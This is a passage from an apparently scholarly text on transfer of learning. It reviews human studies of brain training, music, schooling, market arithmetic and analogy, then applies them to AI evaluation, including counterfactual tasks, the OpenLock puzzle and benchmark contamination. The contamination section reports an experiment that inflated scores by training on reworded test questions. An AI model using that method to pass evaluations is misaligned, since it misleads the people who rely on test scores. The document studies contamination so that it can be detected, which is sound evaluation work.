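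The corrections leave some room for judgement. When their main test found no clear evidence of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever estimate was closest to zero, which lowers the final figure. But the conclusion hardly depends on this choice, because the uncorrected far-transfer estimates with active controls are only 0.03 and 0.04. When they pooled all 134 samples with active controls directly, they got 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. An effect of 0.07 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

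Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition". This goes well beyond their data, which come from programmes that usually lasted weeks or months and from tests taken as soon as the training ended. A few people could also benefit even if the average effect is near zero. In a later article, *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala reply that if the average is zero, gains for some people imply losses for others, and there is no reason to think that training damages the mind. That follows if the average is exactly zero, but if one person in twenty gained 0.5 and everyone else gained nothing, the average would be 0.025, well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

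Near transfer without far transfer also raises the question of what the trainees learned. Working memory normally predicts reasoning and success at school, so if training had enlarged it, Sala and colleagues would expect those to improve too. They think it more likely that people learned tactics suited to a certain kind of memory task. The alternative is that working memory did grow but does not cause good reasoning, and the two are correlated for some other reason. On either account, a high memory score meant something different after training, because the points gained through training came with no improvement in reasoning.

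### Why an untrained comparison group is not enough

A passive control group takes the tests twice with no training in between, like the eight people in Thorndike and Woodworth's study. Comparing trainees with such a group controls for the benefit of having seen the test before. But trainees have also spent weeks on the project, received attention from the researchers, and often come to believe that their minds are sharper. Any of these could make them try harder on the final test.

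Suppose working-memory trainees and passive controls both average 20 on a reasoning test. After a month, the passive controls score 22 and the trainees 25, so training seems to have added three points. If an active control group that spent the month on demanding visual puzzles also went from 20 to 25, the three extra points were not specific to working-memory training.

There is some direct evidence that expectation affects test scores. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes a study in which Foroughi and colleagues gave people one hour of working-memory training, which is very little time to improve anyone's reasoning. Those who expected the training to raise their intelligence scored higher afterwards on a test of fluid intelligence than those with no such expectation. However, the participants who expected a boost had answered a flyer that promised one, so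 the two groups may have differed before the training. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* describes studies of placebo effects in this field as few, small and inconsistent.

Researchers can create expectations without meaning to. *Cognitive Flexibility Training* describes a trial in which researchers told older volunteers in an information booklet that they hoped to find benefits. Most participants later assumed they were in the group receiving the real training. If trainees and controls both believe this, their expectations largely cancel out in the comparison, but a passive control group can hardly believe it because it receives no training.

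Some researchers doubt that the choice of control group matters. Au and colleagues (2020) compared studies with active and passive control groups and found no meaningful difference in how the control groups performed. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some studies more than once, mixed near with far transfer, and classed undemanding activities as active controls. They estimate the placebo effect on far transfer from working-memory training at 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations at most, and report none for video games.

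What a control group does can matter more than its label. A laboratory in Padua repeatedly found medium to large benefits, including far transfer, from one memory exercise for older people. Its control groups often filled in biographical questionnaires. Another team compared the same exercise with a demanding visual search task and found small near transfer and no far transfer.

The evidence for Gobet and Sala's view is mostly indirect, since it comes from comparing studies that used active controls with studies that didn't, and those studies may differ in other ways. An experiment with both active and passive control groups avoids this problem. The 2013 experiment had both and found no far transfer relative to either, so a passive control group does not guarantee a false positive. But if a difference does appear, a tester with only a passive control group cannot tell what caused it.

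### Chess, music and brain-training apps

Chess and music lessons are longer and richer than n-back training, and many schools offer them partly in the hope that they help with other subjects. The evidence on chess is limited. Sala and colleagues started with a meta-analysis of 24 studies and dropped 18, mostly because the studies had no test before the lessons, relied on questionnaires, or let pupils choose whether to take part. After adding three others, they had nine samples with an average far-transfer effect of 0.13. Only three of the nine had active controls, and their average effect was 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25. These results give no reason to expect a useful benefit, though they are too imprecise to rule one out.

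There is more research on music. Across 36 samples of children, Sala and colleagues found an effect of 0.19 for music training, which fell to 0.03 in the 18 samples with active controls. Sala and Gobet reached a similar conclusion in a separate 2020 meta-analysis. But Bigand and Tillmann (2022), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the data from that meta-analysis and found a significant effect of 0.234.

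Their main objection is that Sala and Gobet removed near-transfer results for the children who had music lessons but not for the active controls. If the controls had language lessons, for example, and the outcome was a language test, the study compared far transfer from music with near transfer from language. Music could then look useless even if it helped a little. This is a fair criticism of any active control group whose activity resembles the test. Even so, 0.234 is a small effect, which would put the average musically trained child ahead of about 59 per cent of the controls. Music may be an exception to the general pattern, but the effect is far too small to reverse it.

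Recent trials of commercial and clinical programmes fit the pattern too. Sutton, Catling and colleagues (2025), in *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, asked 103 healthy people aged 60 to 84 to spend at least 15 minutes a day for three months on either the brain-training app Peak or a collection of card and board games. The Peak users improved at the games they practised. But they did no better than the other group on tests of memory, attention, speed or finding words, even though Peak includes games very similar to one of the memory tests.

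*Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight trials in people with mild cognitive impairment, a condition between normal ageing and dementia. The average far-transfer effect was 0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.81, and it fell to 0.00 when one unusually favourable trial was excluded. The trials are too few and too weak to show that such training fails, but they are also not a good reason for patients to rely on it.

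Even a very small change of task can stop a skill from carrying over. Rennie and Astle (2025), in *Up, down, and all around?*, showed 168 adults an arrangement of coloured arrows, hid it, and then showed one arrow again with its colour and angle slightly altered. One group practised judging the change in colour, and another practised judging the change in angle with the same displays. A third group practised both judgements, and an active control group practised remembering digits.

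After 12 sessions, the colour group was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than the controls at judging colour but no better at judging angle. The angle group was 2.5 points more accurate at angle and 2.0 points less accurate at colour. Speed carried over more widely. The angle group answered the colour questions about 197 milliseconds faster than the controls, though they may have been trading accuracy for speed. People who practised both judgements improved at both, which suggests that varied practice helps mainly by including more of what the test requires.

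### Cases where learning carried further

*Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) analyses one of the better-designed studies to report far transfer. Researchers randomly assigned 30 American schools to a reading programme or to their usual teaching. The programme taught reading through science and social studies from the first to the third year of primary school. When the pandemic closed classrooms, pupils in both groups received the third-year lessons, so the study compares three years of the programme with one. At the end of the third year, pupils in the programme schools were 0.13 standard deviations ahead in reading. A year later, they were 0.14 ahead in mathematics, which the programme did not teach.

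The mathematics test makes this less surprising, because it consisted mostly of word problems. In one sample question, a cafeteria manager ordered 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, 879 more than on Thursday, and pupils had to find Thursday's order. A child who reads carelessly may add the numbers instead of subtracting. Gilbert and Kim estimate that better reading accounts for about half of the gain in mathematics, assuming that no unmeasured factor improved both subjects. The other half remains unexplained. The half attributed to reading fits Thorndike's account of transfer, since both tests require reading. In terms of what the pupils had to do, the transfer is much nearer than the names of the school subjects suggest.

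The same question arises with other positive results. *First demonstration of effective spatial training for near transfer to spatial performance* reports that spatial exercises improved eight-year-olds' mathematics in a study that controlled for expectation and engagement. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, pooled 105 studies and found average effects of 0.75 on near transfer and 0.47 on far transfer, including to mathematical skills, creative thinking and reasoning. The uncorrected averages for memory training were much lower, at 0.30 and 0.12 respectively. This may be partly because programmers practise skills that mathematics and reasoning tests also require, such as breaking a problem into steps and keeping track of variables. The programming averages also combine comparison groups that had other lessons with groups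 that had none, so they are open to the same doubts that discredited the early memory-training results.

Schooling gives the best evidence that learning can have broad effects. People who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because people with high scores choose to stay. To reduce this bias, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, used studies that had some way of accounting for it. Some adjusted for intelligence measured before the extra schooling. Others compared people who left school before and after a change in the law, or children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. Across more than 600,000 people, each additional year of education added about one to five IQ points, or 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations.

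Researchers disagree about what the extra IQ points represent. Schooling might raise a general ability that improves performance on every test, or it might teach particular skills, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, that intelligence tests happen to include. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) compared these explanations using data from more than a thousand Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of tests at about 70. Models that linked education directly to particular tests fitted better than a model in which education worked through general ability. The study covers only one group of people, and such models can't prove causation. But it shows that a higher IQ is not enough to establish a general improvement. Establishing that would require higher scores on tests that share little with what schools teach.

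Sala and colleagues argue that if years of demanding lessons have only a modest effect on general ability, a few weeks of brain training can hardly do more. That seems right, but the same difference in length means that brain-training studies provide little evidence about long and varied learning. A school year contains roughly a thousand hours of teaching, more than a hundred times as much as Jaeggi's longest course.

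Some transfer takes less than a year and doesn't require a rise in general ability. In one experiment, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tested whether people who learn statistics use it outside the classroom. Interviewers telephoned students on a statistics course and said they were conducting an opinion survey about sport. One of their questions was why baseball's best newcomer of the year usually does less well the following season. A good answer is that an exceptional season partly reflects luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Students called at the end of the course gave such answers more often than students called at the beginning, although nobody had told them that the survey was related to statistics.

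Fong, Krantz and Nisbett also found that less than half an hour of training on the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones, improved people's reasoning about everyday problems. At first it made no difference whether the training examples came from the same domain as the test problems. When Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested people two weeks later, those who faced problems from a new domain had lost more of the benefit but still did better than untrained people.

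Long study of a subject also affects how people reason. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) followed American graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry. Over two years, the psychology students' scores on everyday problems in statistics and research methods rose by about 70 per cent, while the chemistry students' scores barely changed. Psychologists spend much of their training on noisy data about people, which chemists have less need to study. The students applied rules from their discipline to daily life, as Judd's schoolboys applied the principle of refraction to a new depth of water, and neither group need have become more intelligent to do so.

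These studies narrow the conclusion that Sala and colleagues draw. People who practise an exercise to strengthen a mental ability usually get better at that exercise and closely related ones. People who learn a broadly applicable principle can use it in many situations, though they often fail to notice when it applies. Years of varied education appear to have wider effects than either.

### What a tester may infer about machines

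Far transfer from narrow training is so rare in people that it can't be a requirement for "human-level" generality. If a language model is trained further on chess problems and gets no better at analysing contracts, that doesn't show that it lacks human generality, because a person who took chess lessons would probably get no better at analysing contracts either. A machine that showed a lot of far transfer would be unlike people in this respect, and might well surpass them.

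The failure also would not show that the machine learns as people do. Working-memory training adds very little to what an adult has already learned. Someone who is awake for 14 hours a day has been awake for about 92,000 hours by the age of 18, while Jaeggi's longest course lasted eight hours. An adult volunteer already has a language, arithmetic, years of practice at solving problems and a good deal of experience with tests. A few hours of n-back may add nothing to reasoning because the volunteer has already gained most of the benefit that exercise can bring.

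Pretraining is more like an upbringing than a course of memory training, since it supplies most of what the model knows and covers a great variety of material. The failure of memory training in adults therefore gives little reason to expect that pretraining on many subjects will produce only narrow skills. The evidence on schooling is more relevant, and it suggests that long, varied learning can have broad effects. Even this comparison is loose, because a child learns by acting in the world and from far less text, and because a model's pretraining may include the tests later used to evaluate it, which is much rarer at school.

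Fine-tuning on one kind of task looks more like memory training, because it adds something narrow to a system that has already learned a great deal. But this resemblance isn't enough to predict its effects, because fine-tuning can change any of a model's numerical values, can use many more examples than a person could work through, and can make the model worse at other things. Whether its benefits spread has to be tested on models. The human studies suggest one hypothesis to test, that improvement will be greatest on tasks that share the most with the training. They also show how easily a poor comparison group can mislead.

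The training studies also do not show that people lack general ability. They measure whether a particular activity changes reasoning, and a result of zero is compatible with any level of reasoning at the start. The participants in an n-back study show a good deal of generality. They understand an odd new task from a short explanation, begin doing it within minutes and improve over the following days. This is quick learning, the second of the claims people make when they call a system general. Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that human abilities are more specialised than people think, but the failure of brain training is not evidence for that view.

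Two inferences carry over from people to machines because they depend on the logic of testing, not on how brains work. The first is that if a system has practised tasks like those in a test, a higher score does not by itself show a broader improvement. People who trained their memory scored higher on memory tests but reasoned no better. Training a model on exercises resembling a benchmark may likewise raise its score without improving the ability the benchmark was meant to indicate. The second is that a gain means little without a suitable comparison. Testers do not need to control for a model's expectations, as they do for a person's, but further training of almost any kind may teach a model to follow instructions or present its answers in the required form. A tester who compared it with a model that had no further training would count this as transfer.

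The human evidence also explains why employers can trust a hard medical examination, even though studying for one probably does little for general ability. The questions sample what candidates learned over years of lectures, reading and work with patients, and most candidates who can answer them know much more than the examiners asked about. A person or a model that had learned only the answers to past papers might get the same mark and know little else.

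## Choosing how far the test lies from what was learned

A medical examination can stay close to what candidates have studied, because employers mainly want to know whether they learned it. A test of whether a person or a machine can go beyond its training has to use tasks further from that training. They may differ in subject, place or the delay since learning, and a learner may cope with one of these changes but not another. Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* sets out nine dimensions for describing a case of transfer, instead of just calling it near or far.

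### Nine dimensions of transfer

Three of the dimensions describe what the learner carries over. The *learned skill* may be a specific procedure, such as long division, or a general principle, such as the law of large numbers. The *performance change* may be in speed, accuracy or approach. In Rennie and Astle's experiment, practice at judging angles made people faster at judging colours but no more accurate. *Memory demands* depend on how much the learner has to recall. A pupil whose worksheet has the heading "Pythagoras" only has to carry out the method, while a carpenter checking that a corner is square also has to think of using it.

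The other six dimensions describe the context, and the 1986 telephone survey of statistics students differed from their course on five of them. The *knowledge domain* changed from statistics to baseball, and the *physical context* from a classroom to wherever the student answered the telephone. The *functional context*, or purpose of the activity, changed from passing a course to giving opinions. The *social context* changed from a class to a conversation with a stranger, and the *modality* from written exercises to speech. The sixth dimension, *temporal context*, is the time between learning and testing, which was short because the interviewers called while the course was ending.

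Barnett and Ceci conclude that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. Suppose a lesson raises scores in a new subject by 0.6 standard deviations the same afternoon but has no effect on them two years later. The average of 0.3 describes neither result, and it would change if researchers ran more studies of one kind. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, while other important conditions remained untested. The near-zero average that Sala and colleagues found for brain training still stands, since their results were consistent across programmes, but it applies only to tests taken soon after training.

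### Arithmetic in markets and schools

Arithmetic is a good test case because the sums can stay much the same while the setting changes. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,436 children who sold goods in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 pupils from Delhi schools with no experience of selling. Most of the market children were still at school, and nearly all the others had attended for years.

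In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods from each of 201 children. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the two prices, 16 and 21 rupees, add them to make 37, and subtract that from 200. With one chance to correct a mistake, 95 to 98 per cent of the children gave the right total in each of three purchases, mostly without paper. On a standard Indian numeracy test, however, only 54 per cent of the same children could subtract one two-digit number from another, and only 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. They did even worse when the researchers read similar problems aloud, so the written format was not the obstacle.

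The table gives results from Delhi as percentages of correct answers. The first three rows come from one study and the last two from a later one.

| Task | Market children | School children |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales (at the child's own stall, or in a pretend market) | 96–99 | 51–69 |
| Hypothetical sales, pen and paper allowed | 76 | 96 |
| Written division | 15 | 56 |
| Abstract subtraction and division, read aloud | 45 | 59 |
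| Word problem about shopping, no pen and paper | 36 | 1 |

In the first pretend market, the school children had pen, paper and unlimited time. When Banerjee and colleagues took these away in the later study, only 10 per cent of the school children gave the right change, while 85 per cent of the market children got their real sales right. The word problem was about a boy who takes 200 rupees to market and buys two vegetables. Banerjee and colleagues chose it because school children often see word problems and market children often handle such purchases.

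The researchers also tested other explanations. Paying market children for correct answers made no difference. Encouraging them, or starting with familiar market problems, reduced their stress but did not improve their abstract subtraction.

The paper's title overstates these results. The school children solved 96 per cent of the hypothetical sales when they could use paper and take their time, so they could apply school arithmetic to shopping, but they lacked a quick way to do it in their heads. The market children's poor division is also weak evidence, because selling vegetables rarely requires long division. Subtraction is a fairer comparison because every sale involves giving change, and the gap in subtraction was still large in Kolkata. Comparisons between the two groups also need some caution, because nobody assigned the children to markets or schools at random, and the school children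 were about a grade ahead.

Banerjee and colleagues also gave the market children problems that were progressively less like their usual sales. The children got 96 per cent right in hypothetical sales of their own goods at the usual price, 88 per cent with a new price, 69 per cent with a second item, and 61 per cent when the goods were also priced in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight. They used pen and paper more often as the problems became less familiar. However, the largest fall came with the second item, which made the problem longer as well as less familiar. Researchers who build a series of increasingly distant tests have to keep the difficulty constant, or at least measure it on people who know all the versions equally well.

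### Whether the learner finds the connection

Children who worked in Delhi markets did no better on abstract sums when researchers suggested thinking of them as sales, so missing the connection was probably not their only problem. In other cases, people know everything they need to solve a problem but don't use it.

The best-known example is a puzzle that *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used, in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue around the tumour, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Fewer than 10 per cent of people think of this on their own.

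Gick and Holyoak first had students memorise three stories, supposedly for a test of recall. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined so that only small groups can pass. He divides his army and sends small groups down different roads at the same time. The students then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 who read that one of the stories might give them a hint, 11 solved it (92 per cent). Of the 15 who did not read this, only 3 solved it (20 per cent), and probably only one of them had used the story. Both groups remembered the story about equally well. In another experiment, one group of 17 students memorised only the fortress story. Of these students, 41 per cent solved the problem without a hint, and the total rose to 76 per cent after they received one.

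These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that students with a hint were significantly more likely to give the analogous solution.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's work helps explain why the students missed the connection. She distinguishes a situation's surface (the objects in it and what they are like) from its structure (how they are related, especially which events cause which others). The fortress and the tumour share a structure but have almost no surface features in common.

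In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), 30 students read 32 stories. About a week later, they read new stories and wrote down any of the original ones that came to mind. In one original, a hawk gives some of her feathers to a hunter who has just shot at her and missed, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In a new story with a similar surface, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later uses them to shoot her. In a new story with a similar structure, a country sells computers to a neighbour that had attacked it and failed, and the neighbour promises peace.

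Stories with a similar surface reminded students of the original 78 per cent of the time, and stories with a similar structure only 44 per cent. But when the students compared the stories side by side, they rated the structural matches a much better basis for drawing conclusions, at 4.4 out of 5 against 2.8 for the surface matches. People can recognise a good analogy when they see both halves of it, but they tend to recall stories with a similar surface instead.

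The psychologist Douglas Detterman, who argued in 1993 that transfer is rare, did not count success after a hint as transfer, because he thought people who use a story when an experimenter tells them to are following instructions. This seems too strict. Gick and Holyoak's hint left students to work out which of the three stories to use and how a general resembles a doctor. Their success also depended on having learned the story, which is enough for it to count as transfer.

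Detterman's objection is reasonable when someone uses the hinted score to predict what people will do on their own, because in ordinary life there is seldom anyone present who knows which old lesson applies. A tester who reports only one of the two scores leaves out either what the learner can do with a hint or what the learner will do without one.

Most AI benchmarks resemble the hinted condition. The questions have a familiar format, and the prompt often names the skill required and contains nothing irrelevant. A tester could copy Gick and Holyoak's design to find out whether a model makes the connection unaided. One version of the prompt would contain a useful example among irrelevant material, a second would add a hint that some of the material might help, and a third would omit the example. If a model solved 75 per cent of the problems with the hint, 30 per cent without it and 10 per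 cent without the example, the model could use the example but usually failed to notice unaided that the example applied.

### Keeping the structure and changing the surface

Gentner's distinction also suggests a direct way to test what a model has learned, by changing the surface of a problem while keeping its structure. A model that has learned the structure should do about as well on the new version. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used "counterfactual tasks", which change an assumption that people normally take for granted. One task was arithmetic in base 9, where 27 + 15 makes 43 instead of 42, though the method of adding and carrying is the same. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 scored above chance on most of the changed tasks but did worse than on the usual ones. This suggests that they had learned something general but also relied on patterns that held only under the usual conditions.

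In 2024, researchers at Apple applied the same idea to school word problems. Their benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, turned existing questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, although the strongest lost little. Scores fell much more when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. A problem with new numbers may be a semantic duplicate of one in the training data, in which case solving it shows very little transfer.

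A drop in a model's score is hard to interpret without a human comparison, because people also find arithmetic in base 9 awkward. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) provides such a comparison. It responds to a 2023 study in which Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 matched or outperformed students on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver is told that *a b c d* becomes *a b c e* and has to say what *i j k l* becomes. Most people answer *i j k m*.

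Lewis and Mitchell gave letter-string analogies to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the alphabet printed in a changed order. If *e* and *m* swap places, for example, *m* comes after *d* and *e* comes after *l*. So if *a b c d* changes to *a b c m*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k e*. On simple problems, people did nearly as well as with the normal alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On complex problems the difference was smaller, because people and models did poorly even with the normal alphabet.

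Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these problems also test counting. To apply a rule in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to find the positions. It did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. For the version with code, 46 per cent of mistakes followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier work.

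This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the analogies in some form, but it does not show that counting was the obstacle. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned step by step first, so the improvement could have come from the reasoning, the code or both. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, which is most of what the simplest problems require.

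The two sides' claims were partly about different systems. GPT-4 was less robust than people when it answered immediately, but about as accurate as people when it had room to reason and could run code. Lewis and Mitchell left the testing of models trained specifically for reasoning to later work. Models now routinely reason at length and run code before they answer, so the failures of 2024 are poor evidence about current systems.

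### A lock puzzle coded on the nine dimensions

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) compared how newer models and people use earlier solutions. It used OpenLock, a computer puzzle with seven levers and a door. In each attempt, the solver moves two levers and then tries the door. Three combinations open it, and the solver has 30 attempts to find them all. In one version, a single lever releases three others, any of which then unlocks the door. In the other, any of three levers releases a single lever that unlocks the door. The remaining levers do nothing.

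The models were GPT-5.2, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, all released in late 2025. Each model did 30 runs on each kind of puzzle. In another 30 runs per kind, the prompt also described all three solutions to an earlier puzzle with the same structure but different lever positions. The human figures are from Edmonds and colleagues' 2018 experiment.

Barnett and Ceci's dimensions show how far the models had to transfer what they read.

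| Dimension | From the earlier puzzle to the new one | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A principle: which levers release which | – |
| Performance change | Fewer attempts to find all three solutions | – |
| Memory demands | The earlier solutions are in the prompt, but the model has to see how they apply | Small |
| Knowledge domain | Lever puzzle to lever puzzle | Very small |
| Physical context | Same simulated setting, with the levers moved | Very small |
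| Temporal context | Both puzzles in one prompt | None |
| Functional context | Both are puzzles to solve | None |
| Social context | The model works alone both times | None |
| Modality | From reading solutions to exploring by trial, both in text | Moderate |

This is near transfer by human standards. It is also unusually easy to classify, because the researchers supplied the source task, which is unknown for most benchmarks.

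The next table shows the average number of attempts that people and models used.

| | Without earlier puzzle | With earlier puzzle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | +11% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | −18% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10% |

Only the changes for people and Gemini were statistically significant. Three of the models were better than people at the puzzle itself, but people gained more from earlier experience and gained it sooner. People with earlier experience found their first solution after 4.99 attempts on average, compared with 8.97 for those without it. Earlier experience did not make any model significantly quicker to find its first solution. Gemini and DeepSeek benefited only after finding it. Gemini then needed a further 1.13 attempts to find its second solution,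 compared with 3.30 without earlier experience. *Grounding Before Generalizing* concludes that people apply an abstract structure at once, that models have to explore the new setting first, and that the difference is "not merely quantitative, but qualitative".

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Knowing the structure doesn't help with the first guess in a new puzzle. Three of the 42 ordered pairs of different levers open the door, so anyone's first guess succeeds one time in 14. After that, someone who knows the structure can make better use of seeing which levers move. But people had solved earlier puzzles themselves, while the models had only read solutions, so some of the human gain may have come from practice with the game. A fairer comparison would use people and models that had all played before, some of them on puzzles with the other structure.

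Gemini also had less room to improve. Without help, it found its first solution after 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than people needed with experience. Its second solution took 1.13 attempts, close to the minimum of one, so it clearly used the structure once it had one solution to apply it to. It is more surprising that GPT-5.2 did not benefit at all, given how similar the two puzzles were.

### Distance for a person and distance for a model

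People make all of these judgements about distance, and what looks near to a person may be far for a model. Lewis and Mitchell found direct evidence of this using problems in which the solver fills a gap in a grid of numbers. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, people did as well as before but the models' accuracy fell sharply. When they replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, which looks like a bigger change, neither people nor models did much worse. In a test with stories, changing the order of the possible answers affected the models but not people.

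Some of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions also mean little for a model. The time between learning and testing matters for people because they may forget, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it further. Physical setting does not apply directly either, though a change of harness may affect a model as a change of room affects a person.

The taxonomy is still useful as a list of things to vary and record. Human judgements of distance also matter because people decide where to use these systems. A hospital that rearranges its forms will expect the software to handle the change as well as the staff do, and a test with rearranged forms checks whether it does. But a tester can't assume that a model's score will fall steadily as the distance judged by people increases.

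Distance could instead be measured from the model's training data, most simply by finding the training example closest to each test item. A program can turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compare the lists. This requires access to the training data. It would also tend to repeat the mistake of Gick and Holyoak's students, since a story about a fortress and a problem about a tumour would look unrelated. Comparing the steps of the solutions instead of the wording of the questions might reveal more of the shared structure.

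A second measure is how surprising the model finds the text of the item. If the text has *N* fragments and the model gave the *i*th fragment a probability *pᵢ* before seeing it, the average surprise in bits is

−(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *pᵢ*

A fragment with a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum, and a fragment with a probability of one in 1,024 adds ten. This measure needs only the model's probabilities, and it would show whether a shuffled alphabet is much less probable under the model than the ordinary one. However, it also mainly reflects how familiar the wording is, and a problem can be new even when its wording is familiar, or old even when its wording is odd.

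A third measure comes closer to Thorndike's idea of common elements. A tester who can inspect the model can calculate how training on a source example would adjust its numerical values, do the same for a target example, and measure the angle between the two adjustments. If *s* and *t* are the two lists of adjustments, the cosine of the angle is

(*s* · *t*) ÷ (|*s*| × |*t*|)

The result is 1 if the adjustments point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if learning one task would make the model worse at the other. By this measure, two tasks are near if learning them changes the same parts of the model in the same way, even if the tasks look very different to people. The calculation holds only for small adjustments at one moment in training, so it may not predict the effect of a long course of training.

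The tester also has to choose the measure before seeing the scores. If a task counts as far because the model failed it, the claim that models fail at far transfer is true by definition. To avoid this, the tester can rank a set of tasks by the third measure, train the model on the source task, and check whether its gains shrink as the tasks get farther from the source. If this pattern appears and also holds for new tasks and other models, the measure predicts transfer and gives "far" a meaning for machines.

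## Checking whether the test overlaps with the training data

A test item cannot be far from the training data if the data contain it or something equivalent. Such contamination can turn a test of transfer into a test of memory. A tester can search the training data for the test items, or use items that the model can't have seen.

### Searching for copies

The simplest method is to search for long runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. This kind of search is fast enough to run on very large collections of text, and it catches word-for-word copies that developers pick up by accident when they collect web pages.

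Searching for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data misses rewordings. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. "She eats three for breakfast every morning", bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the question, and in its version she "consumes three of them for her morning meal". She still earns $18 a day, but a search for shared runs of ten words doesn't match the two questions. They are semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words, so learning one is enough to solve the other.

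Yang and colleagues reworded whole benchmarks in this way and trained small models on the reworded questions. The score of Meta's Llama 2 13B rose from 28.7 to 95.3 per cent on GSM8K, and from 54.8 to 85.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects. This was a deliberate attempt to cheat, with up to 16 passes through the reworded MMLU questions, so it shows how much duplicates can inflate scores, not how much they usually do. Word matching also flags questions that are not duplicates. For example, it matches two different MMLU questions about abstract algebra because both offer the same four answers, from "True, True" to "False, True".

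Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of texts, catches many rewordings. But the tester has to choose a similarity threshold. If it is high, the search misses duplicates, and if it is low, the search returns thousands of texts that are merely on the same topic. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, checked 128,408 pairs of training and test texts. Fewer than 1 per cent of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60 to 85 per cent of pairs above 0.8, so even the closest matches included many false alarms. The search can also miss a translated question unless the program that produces the embeddings has learned to match texts across languages.

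Researchers can use a language model to separate real duplicates from false alarms. For each test item, Yang and colleagues retrieved the most similar training texts and asked GPT-4 whether any of them posed the same problem. They found duplicates of 8 to 18 per cent of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, in widely used pretraining collections, and of 12.8 per cent in a set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. A developer who trains on machine-written exercises can therefore contaminate a model without copying any test items.

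The judge checks only what the embedding search retrieves, and it makes mistakes. When Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge on competition problems, it missed about 30 per cent of the cases in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. Judging also takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines all three searches to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. That makes nearly five million possible pairs, and pretraining collections are far larger, with billions of documents.

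Any search for duplicate questions would miss some training material that is useful for answering them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing the questions can leave fragments of solutions, discussions of the answers, and the outputs of other models that had seen the questions. For example, a forum post may explain the trick behind a problem without stating the problem.

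### Writing new tests

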